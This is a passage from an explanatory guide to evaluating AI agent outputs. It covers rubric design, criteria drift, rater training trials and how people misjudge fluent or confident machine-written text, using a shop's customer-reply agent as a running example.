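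For graded qualities, developers still need weights. Freitag and colleagues counted a minor translation error as 1 point, a minor punctuation error as 0.1 and a garbled passage as 25. For major errors, they tried weights from 1 to 10 and repeatedly resampled the data to see how stable the ranking of systems was. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and distinguishing the systems. But a stable ranking may not reflect what readers care about. A shop can check this more directly by applying each candidate rule to the replies its experts sorted at the start and seeing which rule reproduces their decisions.

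### Who writes the criteria

Zhang and colleagues found that rubrics written by a language model helped raters much less than rubrics written by people, although a model can produce a plausible one in seconds. Two experienced annotators judged 100 pairs of answers with each kind of rubric. They picked the better answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics but only 61% with rubrics written by Google's Gemini, where guessing would give 50%. When Gemini was the judge, its accuracy fell from 83% with the human rubrics to 54% with its own.

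With 100 pairs, the 31-point gap is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so chance cannot explain it. But the gap is probably larger than a team would see in everyday work, because the researchers deliberately kept misleading pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. The annotators also didn't judge any pairs without a rubric, so the experiment doesn't show whether Gemini's criteria made their judgments worse or merely failed to improve them.

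The generated criteria mostly missed what the task implied but did not state. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, but the generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the generated criteria matched between 26% and 54% of the human ones. A model that has not seen the shop's damage policy would likely write a sensible rubric for the lamp case that covers courtesy and clarity but still passes the refusal.

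Reading over a generated rubric may not reveal such gaps. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) compared human-written and model-written lists of facts for checking summaries. Annotators found the two kinds about equally good, but the human lists worked substantially better for scoring individual summaries of shorter texts. Developers who use a model to draft criteria should therefore test the draft on outputs with reference scores, including some that look good but are wrong.

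Another approach is to derive the criteria from how people correct an agent. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) had 30 people each complete 20 tasks with an agent, writing abstracts for research papers or making charts. A model drafted criteria for each task and revised them to match as the person edited the output, sent comments and overruled the automatic checks.

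The researchers then scored the agent's first attempts, which the participants had since revised. These attempts averaged 98.3% for abstracts and 88.7% for charts under criteria that a model had written alone, but 82.3% and 66.4% under the revised criteria. The revised criteria caught about as many failures in abstracts as rubrics that the participants had written themselves, and 17.9% more in charts.

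The comparison with human rubrics is not quite fair, because each participant wrote one general rubric for all abstracts or all charts, while the revised criteria were specific to a task. It is also somewhat circular. If a user changes the colours in a chart and the model turns that change into a criterion, the first attempt is bound to fail it. Lower scores don't prove that a rubric is better, since arbitrary criteria also lower scores.

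Wang and colleagues also checked how personal the criteria were, counting a criterion as shared if more than 60% of the other users' rubrics for the same task covered it. About 68% of the criteria for abstracts and 71% of those for charts were shared. The rest included preferences such as whether to number one's points. A shop that took its rubric from one experienced employee would probably get some of that employee's habits along with the policy, so it should ask several people and keep what they have in common.

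### Criteria that change once people see outputs

Shankar and colleagues gave their nine practitioners a tool for writing and testing criteria. The sample task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. They also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants had first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to accept outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. The researchers call these changes *criteria drift*, and they conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before judging outputs. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

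The sample was only nine people, and the model they were checking is long out of date. But the finding is about how people form standards, and it fits what Wang and colleagues saw when users corrected their agents.

Criteria sometimes drift because people learn more about the task. A claims handler who reads a reply with no delivery date may realise for the first time that customers need one. Changing "all" to "most" is more worrying, because the participants may have lowered their standard to what the model could do. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this doubt about its own results. Both people and models changed their criteria after seeing outputs, and the changes may have reflected those particular outputs rather than a better understanding of the task. For example, a team that saw most agents refuse damage claims on day 32 might start to treat refusal as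 normal.

The human rubrics in RubricBench avoid this danger because their writers saw only the user's request, not the answers being compared. Two people wrote each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions. Not seeing the answers keeps the criteria neutral between them, but the writers must imagine how an answer could go wrong. For a shop that tests the same task for months, it seems better to study one batch of replies, freeze the rubric and then score a fresh batch. Developers can add criteria freely while studying the first batch, but they should relax a criterion only if the policy or the customer's needs justify it.

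Raters' standards can also change while the written criteria stay the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves. The researchers tuned an automated evaluator to the first wave's ratings and used it to select new AI ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but ratings of an unchanged human idea rose by 0.44 points over the same period. After adjusting for this, the researchers found no lasting gain. Whenever a team revises a rubric, it should have raters rescore some old outputs to distinguish improvement in the agent from more generous scoring.

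### Many small judgements or one overall judgement

Translation researchers have compared the two approaches for years. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark every error in ten sets of translations, including human ones, for each of two language pairs, English to German and Chinese to English. The translators labelled each error by type and severity. The researchers used the weights described above to turn the errors into scores, then compared these with overall ratings from a 2020 translation competition, whose raters were a mix of researchers, translators and crowd workers.

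The two methods gave very different rankings. For English to German, the competition's ratings put one human translation, a deliberately free paraphrase, last of the ten. The error scores put all three human translations ahead of every machine translation. However, a separate group of professionals gave overall scores from 0 to 6, and these produced much the same ranking as the error scores. A large part of the improvement therefore came from using experts, whichever method they used. On single passages, though, the experts' overall scores and error scores had a correlation of only about 0.5.

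Marking errors seems to help raters agree. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites figures from the 2021 study for agreement between pairs of raters: 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English. Both are well above the agreement for overall scores, but still modest for trained professionals.

Later schemes are simpler. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) notes that a method called Error Span Annotation drops the error types to save time. Raters mark each error only as major or minor, then score the whole translation out of 100. Zouhar and colleagues keep both steps and show raters several translations of the same text at once. With three on the screen instead of one, the time per passage fell from 78 seconds to 54, and the average gap between two raters' scores fell from 20 points to 17. Raters still score each translation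 on the scale, so they don't have to pick a winner when two are equally good. Developers could try the same with several agents' replies to one customer.

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) broke a reference summary of each article into single facts, and crowd workers decided whether each fact appeared in a system's summary. Agreement on the resulting scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.76. When workers from the same pool rated summaries from 1 to 5 instead, alpha was between 0.22 and 0.35, depending on the question.

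The overall ratings had low agreement, but a more serious problem is that workers seem to have rewarded long, attractive summaries and paid little attention to whether the content was the important part of the article. Workers who read the article rated the systems almost exactly as workers did when they saw only the summaries, with a correlation of 0.93. Their ratings also had a correlation of 0.88 with the average length of each system's summaries.

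But the list of facts came from one reference summary, so a summary that made a different, equally reasonable choice of facts lost points. Among four systems in a further test, GPT-3 had the highest overall rating and the lowest share of matching facts. Its summaries may have been attractive but poor, or good in ways the reference summary didn't include, and a checklist built from one reference answer can't be used to determine which. There is also no agreed definition of a "single fact". *QAPyramid* (2024) argues that annotators therefore put different amounts of content into each fact, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

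*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful recent comparison because it tested both approaches on several qualities. Six physicians judged 300 answers to patients' questions, sometimes rating the whole answer and sometimes rating each sentence. The paper measures agreement with Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters choosing at random would pick each category equally often.

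| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentence ratings combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevant to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

For the last column, the researchers combined the sentence ratings into one verdict on the whole answer. They counted an answer as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, as relevant if any sentence was relevant, and as communicating a risk if any sentence did so.

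Physicians can check a medical claim within a sentence, but relevance depends on how the sentences work together. Judging how well an answer communicates risks often means noticing what it leaves out, which raters can't do by checking one sentence at a time. Some of the gain on correctness may be an artefact, because this version of kappa, like AC1, stays high when nearly everything passes. The difference between correctness and relevance is still large enough to guide design. In the lamp reply, raters can check the stated time limit on its own, but they should read the whole reply before judging whether it resolves the complaint.

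Rating by sentence also took nearly twice as long, 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. Rating three sentences per answer gave much the same results as rating six. Sampling sentences works for estimating an agent's average accuracy, but it is a poor way to enforce a must-pass rule, because the one false sentence may be one that nobody read.

### Whether written levels are enough

Describing each level well might make rater training unnecessary. Clark and Rooney (2021) tested a similar idea in *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, with people who train and handle explosives search dogs. The raters watched short videos and scored 11 traits from 1 to 5. For each trait, they scored five clips with only a numbered scale, then five more with a written description of every level.

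In the group that rated dogs trained to find buried explosives, agreement rose noticeably on four traits and fell on three. The reliability of a single rater rose from 0.39 to 0.63 for independence, which is hard to define, but fell from 0.83 to 0.68 for confidence. The raters still liked having the descriptions.

With only five clips for each estimate, many of these changes could be due to chance. The raters also scored different clips the second time, and had more practice by then. The descriptions were weak, since most restated the number in words, such as "no enthusiasm to search" for the lowest level of motivation. The study suggests that vague descriptions don't reliably help, but it is weaker evidence that written levels in general are useless.

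Zouhar and colleagues had more success with fuller descriptions. They compared the older form of Error Span Annotation with a version that had described levels, clearer guidelines and an interactive tutorial. With the new version, the average gap between two translators fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, and they marked 3.5 errors per passage instead of 2.8 but took about 11% longer. The ranking of translation systems was no more stable than before. Because all the changes were made at once, it is unclear how much the level descriptions contributed and how much the tutorial did.

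In *ICLE++*, annotators' scores for overall quality matched exactly for 59% of essays and differed by half a point for another 36%. The rubric did not describe the half-point levels, and the annotators asked for those descriptions and for more scored examples during training. Developers should either describe every level that raters can use or remove the ones they can't describe. They should still have raters practice with feedback, because controlled trials provide stronger evidence for that than for describing levels.

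### The case against long checklists

Critics object that detailed rubrics reward coverage over judgement. An agent that mentions everything collects points for all of it, while a short reply that solves the problem may look incomplete. A checklist also cannot list merits and faults its writers did not foresee, such as the loophole Claude found in the airline's policy.

Several of the experiments support this. Liu and colleagues' list of facts gives credit for each fact included but doesn't penalize padding, so they had to add a penalty for summaries longer than the reference. The physicians agreed far less on relevance when they judged it piece by piece. The automated judges in RubricBench sometimes let the number of minor items outweigh a requirement. RubricBench acknowledges that yes-or-no items may not capture quality in highly subjective tasks such as creative writing.

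The crowd workers who gave overall ratings also favoured longer summaries, even though they had no checklist. Liu and colleagues recommend treating length as a separate quality, which a rubric can do explicitly. For the lamp, one criterion could be that the reply contains nothing the customer doesn't need.

The number of items also seems to matter less than their content. Most human rubrics in RubricBench had four to six items. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash random selections from the human criteria, its accuracy rose from 75% with two items to 85% with eight. Generating more rubrics automatically left its accuracy at about 57%. Two criteria from someone who understood the task therefore helped the judge more than a longer list from a model that had misunderstood it. These results come from an automated judge, and human raters may tire of a long list.

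To catch merits and faults that the criteria don't cover, raters can give an overall score beside the separate ones, as in Zouhar and colleagues' scheme, and write a note when the two conflict. Length and polish can sway overall scores, so it is safer to send conflicting cases to an expert than to add the overall score to the total. If the expert agrees with the note, the developers can correct that output's score immediately and consider a new criterion at the next revision.

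## Training raters: methods and controlled trials

Even with a good rubric, raters can interpret a criterion differently or let one quality of a reply affect how they judge another. Rater training is meant to remove these problems before scoring begins. Most research on it comes from companies, where managers appraise staff, and medical schools, where examiners watch students treat patients.

### Four methods

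Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, sorted training programmes into four types, and later researchers have kept their classification:

| Method | What raters learn | What a trainer might say about the lamp replies |
|---|---|---|
| Rater error training | Common errors and how to avoid them | "Don't let a warm apology raise your score for the remedy." |
| Performance dimension training | What each criterion means | "Remedy means a refund or a replacement, and nothing else." |
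| Behavioural observation training | To notice and record details before judging | "Write down the time limit and the promised action, then score." |
| Frame-of-reference training | What each level looks like in practice | "The experts gave this apology a 1 because it never mentions the damage." |

Error training deals with patterns in scores, such as leniency and *halo*, which is letting one overall impression influence every score. Dimension training tries to stop raters from confusing criteria, sometimes by having them help write the scale. Observation training mostly addresses attention and memory. A manager who rates an employee once a year has forgotten much of what happened, so trainers teach managers to keep notes or a diary. Frame-of-reference training tries to replace each rater's private standard with a shared one.

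Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, note that frame-of-reference training often includes parts of dimension and observation training. For example, a trainer usually has to explain what acknowledgement means before explaining why a reply earned a 1 for it.

### Why warnings about errors can lower accuracy

Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, cite several studies in which error training reduced the errors it targeted. However, the training could also make scores less accurate, depending on what it emphasised.

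The likely reason is that the identical scores associated with halo and the high scores associated with leniency are sometimes correct. The refund reply deserves full marks on all five criteria. A rater who has just heard a warning about halo may take a point off to avoid giving five identical scores, which moves the total away from the reference score. A warning about leniency can likewise lead a rater to score an agent too low when its replies are good.

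Rosales Sánchez and colleagues compared types of training with 85 psychology students, who rated an office worker in a video. The students who received error training knew more about biases, but the group that received all the types of training together gave the ratings closest to the experts' on the worker's main tasks. Knowing about biases was evidently not enough to make the students accurate, though the comparison is rough because each group had fewer than 20 students.

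A warning to raters is probably safer if it names something to check in the output. "Read the time limit even if the tone is good" gives them a specific check, whereas "avoid giving high scores across the board" lowers their scores whatever the output contains.

### A frame-of-reference session

To train raters for the lamp replies, the developers first need reference scores for perhaps 60 replies: 5 to use as anchors, 15 for practice and 40 for a final test. The experts should write down a reason for each score. The session can then run as follows:

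1. **Explain the criteria.** The trainer goes through the rubric and shows anchors for levels that raters might confuse.
2. **Score alone.** Raters score a few practice replies without conferring or seeing the reference scores. Edwards, Yeates and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, interviewed 16 medical examiners and found that they engaged less with a performance if they already knew its agreed score.
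3. **Compare.** Each rater sees their own scores beside the reference scores. The trainer starts with the criterion on which the raters differed most.
4. **Discuss the reasons.** Suppose an agent offered the customer a voucher for the full price. The experts gave it 0 for the remedy because the policy promises a refund or a replacement, but one rater gave it 2 because the customer lost no money. The trainer explains that a voucher forces the customer to shop there again. If the rater can point to a clause that allows vouchers, the reference score is wrong and the experts should change it.
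5. **Score new replies.** Raters apply what they have learned to replies they haven't discussed, and again see how their scores differ from the reference scores.
6. **Take a qualifying test.** Raters score the 40 remaining replies alone. Those who fail get more practice and a different test.

The reasons in step 4 have to be convincing. Some examiners interviewed by Edwards and colleagues moved towards the agreed score, but others dismissed it, particularly when they found the justification weak. In *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback* (2019), 36 experienced raters of ETS and Californian language tests and the GRE said feedback helped most when it was immediate and concise and explained why a score was wrong.

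About half of the test replies should deserve to fail, including some polite ones, because if 90% deserve to pass, a rater who passes everything gets 90% right. The test should also be long enough to limit the risk of qualifying weak raters or rejecting good ones. With 20 replies and a pass mark of 85%, a rater who is right 70% of the time in the long run has an 11% chance of qualifying, and one who is right 90% of the time has a 13% chance of failing. With 40 replies, these risks fall to 2% and 10%.

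Raters may not need to meet for training. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, found that essay raters who worked through the material alone were trained as effectively as those in the more expensive group version. However, Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies and concluded that discussion appeared to be critical where training had worked. Those studies did not isolate the effect of discussion, so Raczynski's direct comparison is better evidence on this point. A team could let raters practise alone, with written reasons for each reference score, and have them meet only to discuss the replies that many of them scored incorrectly.

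### The average effect

Researchers usually express the effect of training as *d*, the difference between the average accuracy of trained and untrained raters, divided by the standard deviation of accuracy among raters. Woehr and Huffcutt combined the trials available in 1994 and obtained a *d* of 0.83 for frame-of-reference training. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater would be more accurate than 80% of untrained ones. In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis with over four times as many studies and obtained 0.50, or 69% by the same assumption.

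Roch and colleagues suggested that the estimates might differ because of the sample sizes, the number of results each analysis combined, and how researchers measured accuracy. An average of a few small trials can easily be too high, so the later figure is probably the better estimate.

The choice of measure matters because a rater who scores every reply one point too low still ranks the replies perfectly. Training that corrected this severity would bring the rater's scores closer to the reference scores but leave their correlation unchanged. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest gains on *Borman's differential accuracy*, which is based on such correlations for each criterion. Training therefore seems to help raters particularly with telling better performances from worse ones. Distance from the reference scores also matters when a team uses a fixed pass mark.

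Neither figure gives the gain from training in points. If untrained raters' average errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, a d of 0.50 is a gain of only 0.1 points. In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) argue that training easily looked effective in earlier studies because they lacked rigorous control groups.

### Trials that found gains

Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, used a more demanding comparison. They randomly divided 36 physiotherapists, none of whom had examined students this way before, into two groups. Everyone first scored three videos of an actor playing a student who tests a patient's hip strength, using a rubric with 15 items worth 0 to 2 points. One group then had two 90-minute online sessions, with feedback on the items that had divided them most, discussions of the criteria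 and another look at the videos. The other group heard an explanation of the rubric and studied it on their own. Both groups then scored three new videos, and a month later they scored three more times. The figures are average weighted kappas between each rater's scores and the correct ones:

| Raters | Before | After | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, trained | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| All, self-study | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
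| Below 0.60 at the start, trained | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Below 0.60 at the start, self-study | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| 0.60 or above at the start, trained | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 or above at the start, self-study | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The trained raters ended up more accurate, but they had also started slightly ahead. The most direct test, which compared how the two groups changed over time, was not significant for the full sample (p = 0.16). It was significant for raters who had started below 0.60 (p = 0.02). There were 25 of these, judging by the reported statistics, and the other 11 had little to gain from either method.

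The trial therefore supports training people who score badly at first, though this evidence is weaker because it comes from only part of the sample. A team could give everyone a short test at the start and train only those who need it. Reading the rubric and practising also helped, at least for a while, and both take very little effort.

Frey-Vogel, Dzara and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, reported a much larger gain. They trained six paediatricians in a three-hour workshop to score junior doctors' teaching on 23 behaviours, and the intraclass correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.64. They describe this as reliability between raters, but their results table compares the raters' scores with experts' scores, so the gain is in accuracy. The share of scores that exactly matched the experts' rose from 26% to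 62%.

The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from using an unfamiliar form for the second time. The team made only three training videos, and the raters may have been scoring performances they had already discussed. When the raters later scored 48 real teaching sessions, differences in their severity accounted for almost none of the variation in scores. Yet the reliability of the whole assessment was only 0.50, partly because the doctors taught about equally well and partly because each doctor's performance varied from session to session and item to item. Training raters can't fix either problem, and a team that compares two similar agents on a handful of complaints will have both.

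### Trials that found none

The earliest trial in Thampy and colleagues' review is a 1980 study by Newble and colleagues. Eighteen examiners scored videos of students examining patients' legs for neurological problems. One group then had no training, another had 30 minutes on the criteria, and a third had the same 30 minutes plus two hours of analysing and discussing a performance. Two months later they all scored the same videos again, and training had not significantly improved their agreement. An early benefit may have worn off by then.

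That explanation doesn't work for a 2014 trial by Weitz, Vinzentius and colleagues, *Effects of a rater training on rating accuracy*. They randomly assigned 11 of 21 physicians to a 90-minute workshop, where they scored and discussed four videos. Only four days later, all 21 physicians assessed physical examinations performed by 242 medical students. The trained physicians were no more accurate than the others when measured against an expert panel, but they were stricter.

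Other studies in the review also found that trained raters were more severe. Pell and colleagues found that untrained examiners gave higher marks than trained ones. Preusche and colleagues found that examiners trained in a three-hour workshop failed more students and varied more in their scores. In a three-day programme in Tanzania, raters often marked performances as average when they were meant to be excellent. Greater severity might be an improvement if the untrained examiners were too lenient, but finding out requires comparing the scores with a reference, which Pell and colleagues did not do.

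A change in raters' severity is a problem for developers even if it is justified, since an agent scored after the training may look worse than its predecessor only because the raters have become stricter. The raters should rescore some old replies, as they should after a change to the rubric.

The reviews are discouraging overall. Vergis and colleagues found 14 studies of training for physicians who assess trainees, and only 4 reported a benefit. Thampy and colleagues found inconsistent effects and no clear relationship between the length of training and its results. They did not grade the quality of the studies, so they could not tell whether the training had failed or the studies were too weak to detect a benefit.

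Small samples probably explain many of the failures. If the true d is 0.50, a trial with 21 raters has about a one-in-five chance of a significant result, and it would need about 64 raters in each group for an 80% chance. Vergis and colleagues report that only two of their 14 studies calculated a sample size in advance, and one of those recruited too few people.

*Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability* (Yeates, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, whose size makes it harder to dismiss. It recruited 171 examiners from 12 medical schools, enough for about a 90% chance of detecting a d of 0.50 if the groups were equal in size. In 35 minutes, the trained examiners watched an excellent and a borderline performance, saw the agreed scores with reasons, and discussed them. All the examiners then scored two new performances, one borderline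 and one good.

Training made no difference to overall accuracy, but it improved accuracy on the borderline performance and moved outlying examiners' scores closer to everyone else's. Thampy and colleagues infer that training may help most near the pass mark, where examiners are least certain. But the examiners had also just seen a scored example of a borderline performance and none of a good one, so training may help with borderline cases in general or with whatever level the examples show. Either way, a team that cares about pass/fail decisions should choose most of its practice replies from close to the pass mark.

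### Agreement without accuracy

Training can make raters agree on wrong answers. Suppose two raters judge the remedy in ten replies. Before training, each is wrong about two different replies, with no overlap between their errors, so they agree on six. The trainer then teaches them a rule that misclassifies two replies. They now agree on all ten, but each is still wrong about two.

If two raters each match the reference scores on 95% of a set of replies, they must agree with each other on at least 90% of it. But raters can also agree because they make the same mistakes, so accuracy is a better target than agreement, provided that the reference scores are right.

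McCusker and Hauenstein separated frame-of-reference training into its content, practice ratings and feedback on those ratings to test which parts produce which gains, and compared the results with a rigorous control group. Repeated practice made raters more accurate, and feedback increased the benefit. The content made raters agree more with each other but did not improve their accuracy. *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs*, a 2000 master's thesis from Virginia Tech, similarly found that feedback without a lecture improved some types of accuracy.

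The question isn't settled, because an older experiment with 99 undergraduates found the opposite. Frame-of-reference training made ratings more accurate, but extra practice with feedback did not. Raters also need to know what the criteria mean before they can practise sensibly. Still, for a team with two hours for training, a short explanation and a long practice period seem likely to work better than a long presentation.

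Training can also improve one kind of agreement and worsen another. In *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency* (2020), raters of spoken English became more consistent in ranking speakers, presumably because of training, but the differences in their severity grew. Developers should therefore check separately how well each rater ranks the test replies and how far that rater's average score is from the reference average.

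### How long the effects last

Gorman and Rentsch (2016), in *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training*, tested raters immediately after frame-of-reference training and again after two weeks in which they didn't use it. The trained raters' scores were closer to the experts' than a control group's were, and the training still helped at the second test.

Watari and colleagues' raters kept most of their gain for a month, but their final test reused three videos. The trained group had discussed two of them in its sessions, so some raters may have remembered the answers. The effect lasted longest in a trial by Holmboe and colleagues, which Vergis and colleagues considered the only high-quality study in their review. Physicians in that trial still agreed better eight months after a four-day workshop, though few teams that score agents will train raters for that long.

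Edwards and colleagues tentatively recommend training raters within 24 to 48 hours of scoring. The evidence for this is weak, since Thampy and colleagues found mixed results even when examiners scored immediately after training. None of the 20 studies examined refresher training, although many institutions require it and programmes that score for months have to decide when to retrain their raters.

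### From rating people to rating agents

Raters in all these trials scored what people did or wrote, not the outputs of AI agents. Raczynski's essay raters did the work most similar to scoring agent outputs, because they judged written text.

The basic task of frame-of-reference training should be the same for agent outputs. Raters have to learn what separates a 1 from a 2, whether they are scoring a student's bedside manner or an agent's apology. Testing raters on new examples should still be useful, and the risk that they become stricter should remain.

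Observation training matters less for short texts such as customer replies, because the rater can reread them, whereas an examiner who looks away may miss a student's mistake. It may be more useful for rating agents that take dozens of steps before answering. A rater could learn to note when the agent looked up the policy, what it found and what it then promised, instead of judging the whole record from memory.

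Training may help raters less when good answers can differ widely. Thampy and colleagues cite a study by Koo and colleagues in which training improved examiners' accuracy on a physical examination but not on tasks that tested communication. A physical examination has fairly fixed steps, while there are many good ways to talk to a patient. Training could even make raters less accurate if the good answers in the practice set are too similar. For example, if every good reply to a customer with a broken lamp offers a refund, raters may learn to mark down replies that offer a replacement. The practice set should therefore include acceptable answers that differ widely.

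The raters' motives differ as well. An examiner who fails a student may have to defend the decision and knows it could affect the student's career. A rater who gives an agent a 1 has no student to confront, so untrained raters may be less lenient to begin with. They may still struggle with machine-written text that is fluent but wrong, and learning to judge it may take a different kind of training.

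Developers can test their own rater training with little extra work. They can randomly choose half of the new raters to have the training session first, give the others the rubric and the same practice replies without feedback, and then have everyone score the same 40 test replies. The second group can have its session afterwards. With a dozen raters, only a very large difference would be statistically significant, but the trainer could still use the errors on each criterion to see what to explain better next time.

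## How people judge machine-written text

When a person writes a clumsy reply, the content is often careless too, so raters can reasonably treat bad prose as a warning. Language models, however, write fluently even when they are wrong, as in the example of the polite refusal. Experiments since 2021 have tested which raters judge the content correctly despite the fluency, and what misleads the others.

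### Untrained raters and short training

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 people whether short texts came from a person or a model. The participants worked through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and each read five stories, news articles or recipes. They were right 57.9% of the time when the model was OpenAI's GPT-2. With its successor, GPT-3, they were right 49.9% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

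The reasons people give for thinking a human or a machine wrote a text matter more for scoring than their guesses. In a sample of 150 explanations from people who had read GPT-3's texts, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or style, and only 25% concerned content. Some people took grammatical errors as a sign of a human writer, while others took them as a sign of a machine.

Clark and colleagues then gave another 1,170 people one of three short trainings. The first group read advice on which features to look at and which to ignore, and was then 52% accurate. The second guessed the source of three practice texts, then saw the answers with explanations, and was 55% accurate. The third compared each practice text with one from the opposite source and was 53% accurate. Only the second training improved accuracy significantly, and its gain was not significant for stories, news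 or recipes alone.

However, the share of raters' reasons that were about content doubled to 50% after those practice texts. The three explained examples changed what raters paid attention to but didn't make them accurate. Frame-of-reference training gives raters much more practice, and it teaches them to judge quality, which is a different skill from identifying machine-written text.

### Crowd workers and teachers

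In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021), crowd workers and three English teachers rated the quality of stories on a scale of 1 to 5. People had written 200 of the stories and GPT-2 the other 200. GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt, so they deserved lower scores, at least for relevance.

| Raters | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
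|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one kind of story each | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd, both kinds side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one kind at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The ranges come from three groups of workers who scored the same human stories on different days. Depending on the day, a researcher could have concluded that GPT-2's stories were about as relevant as the human ones. Karpinska and colleagues suspect that workers who read only incoherent stories give higher scores, and the side-by-side scores support this.

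The teachers saw the difference between the human stories and GPT-2's without a side-by-side display, but comparing their scores with the crowd workers' isn't quite fair. The teachers scored all the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later, so they already had a standard in mind. They said it took them 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most crowd workers scored only one or two stories. Some of the teachers' advantage may therefore have come from practice.

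The teachers also agreed poorly with each other on coherence, with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.2 for both kinds of story. When two of them rescored 60 stories on which they had differed most, one contradicted their own earlier score in about 20% of cases. After discussion, they reached consensus on 80% of the stories. They asked for a standard rubric, which was left out of the experiment to match common practice.

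Scoring 200 stories cost $144 with crowd workers and $187.50 with the teachers, so using experts added only $43.50. Doctors or lawyers would charge far more, so the saving from using generalists depends on the field.

### Qualification tests for crowd workers

Teams that use crowd workers cannot rely on the platform's approval ratings, because customers seldom reject bad work. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) started with 200 workers who each had an approval rate of at least 99% on more than 1,000 tasks. Sixty-two of them failed a simple check of whether they were reading the instructions.

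The workers first studied definitions and examples of six qualities of a summary, then judged three summaries on all six. Only 26 matched the researchers' answers with at most one mistake. These workers could then take an endurance test, which involved scoring 40 more summaries and took about an hour, and 12 finished it. Finding each qualified worker cost about $43.

The researchers then gave the qualified workers a new task, rating how much of one summary's information appeared in another. Alpha was 0.53 among the eight who completed it, compared with 0.08 among 276 workers who had not gone through the tests. Screening clearly produced raters who agreed with each other. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with experts' scores, but the 95% confidence interval, from −0.61 to 0.65, is too wide to show whether they were right.

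The endurance test selects for persistence, and the first test had only 18 judgements. A team that hires crowd workers should add the longer qualifying test given at the end of frame-of-reference training.

### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested directly whether tone hides errors. They had five models summarise news, describe products and answer how-to questions, and used hidden instructions to make some outputs confident and others cautious. Crowd workers marked the errors in each output. The researchers also checked about 60 outputs of each kind themselves. The figures are the share of outputs marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

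| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowd workers judged that cautious outputs contained factual errors three times as often as confident ones, while the researchers judged that they did so half as often. A developer who relied on the crowd would have picked the worse tone. The researchers acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The models are also old, but the experiment concerns how readers respond to confidence, and newer models' outputs can sound just as confident.

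The crowd workers missed most errors even though they had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A stronger measure is to put the relevant source beside the output and have raters mark the passage that supports each claim. In the lamp example, a rater would have to find the 60-day clause before scoring the remedy. Showing the source alone may not be enough, since crowd workers in Liu and colleagues' study gave summaries almost the same ratings whether or not they had read the article.

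Checking facts before judging overall quality also seems to help. Hosking and colleagues had one group of raters give only overall scores, while another looked for specific errors first. The second group's overall scores were more closely related to the errors. This shows that looking for errors first changes what an overall score reflects, but not that raters find more errors.

A bad impression of an output can also distort how raters judge its facts. When an output answered a different request from the one shown, crowd workers rated it lower for factual accuracy, although they had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. A team could avoid some of this by having different raters judge facts and style.

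### Length and formatting

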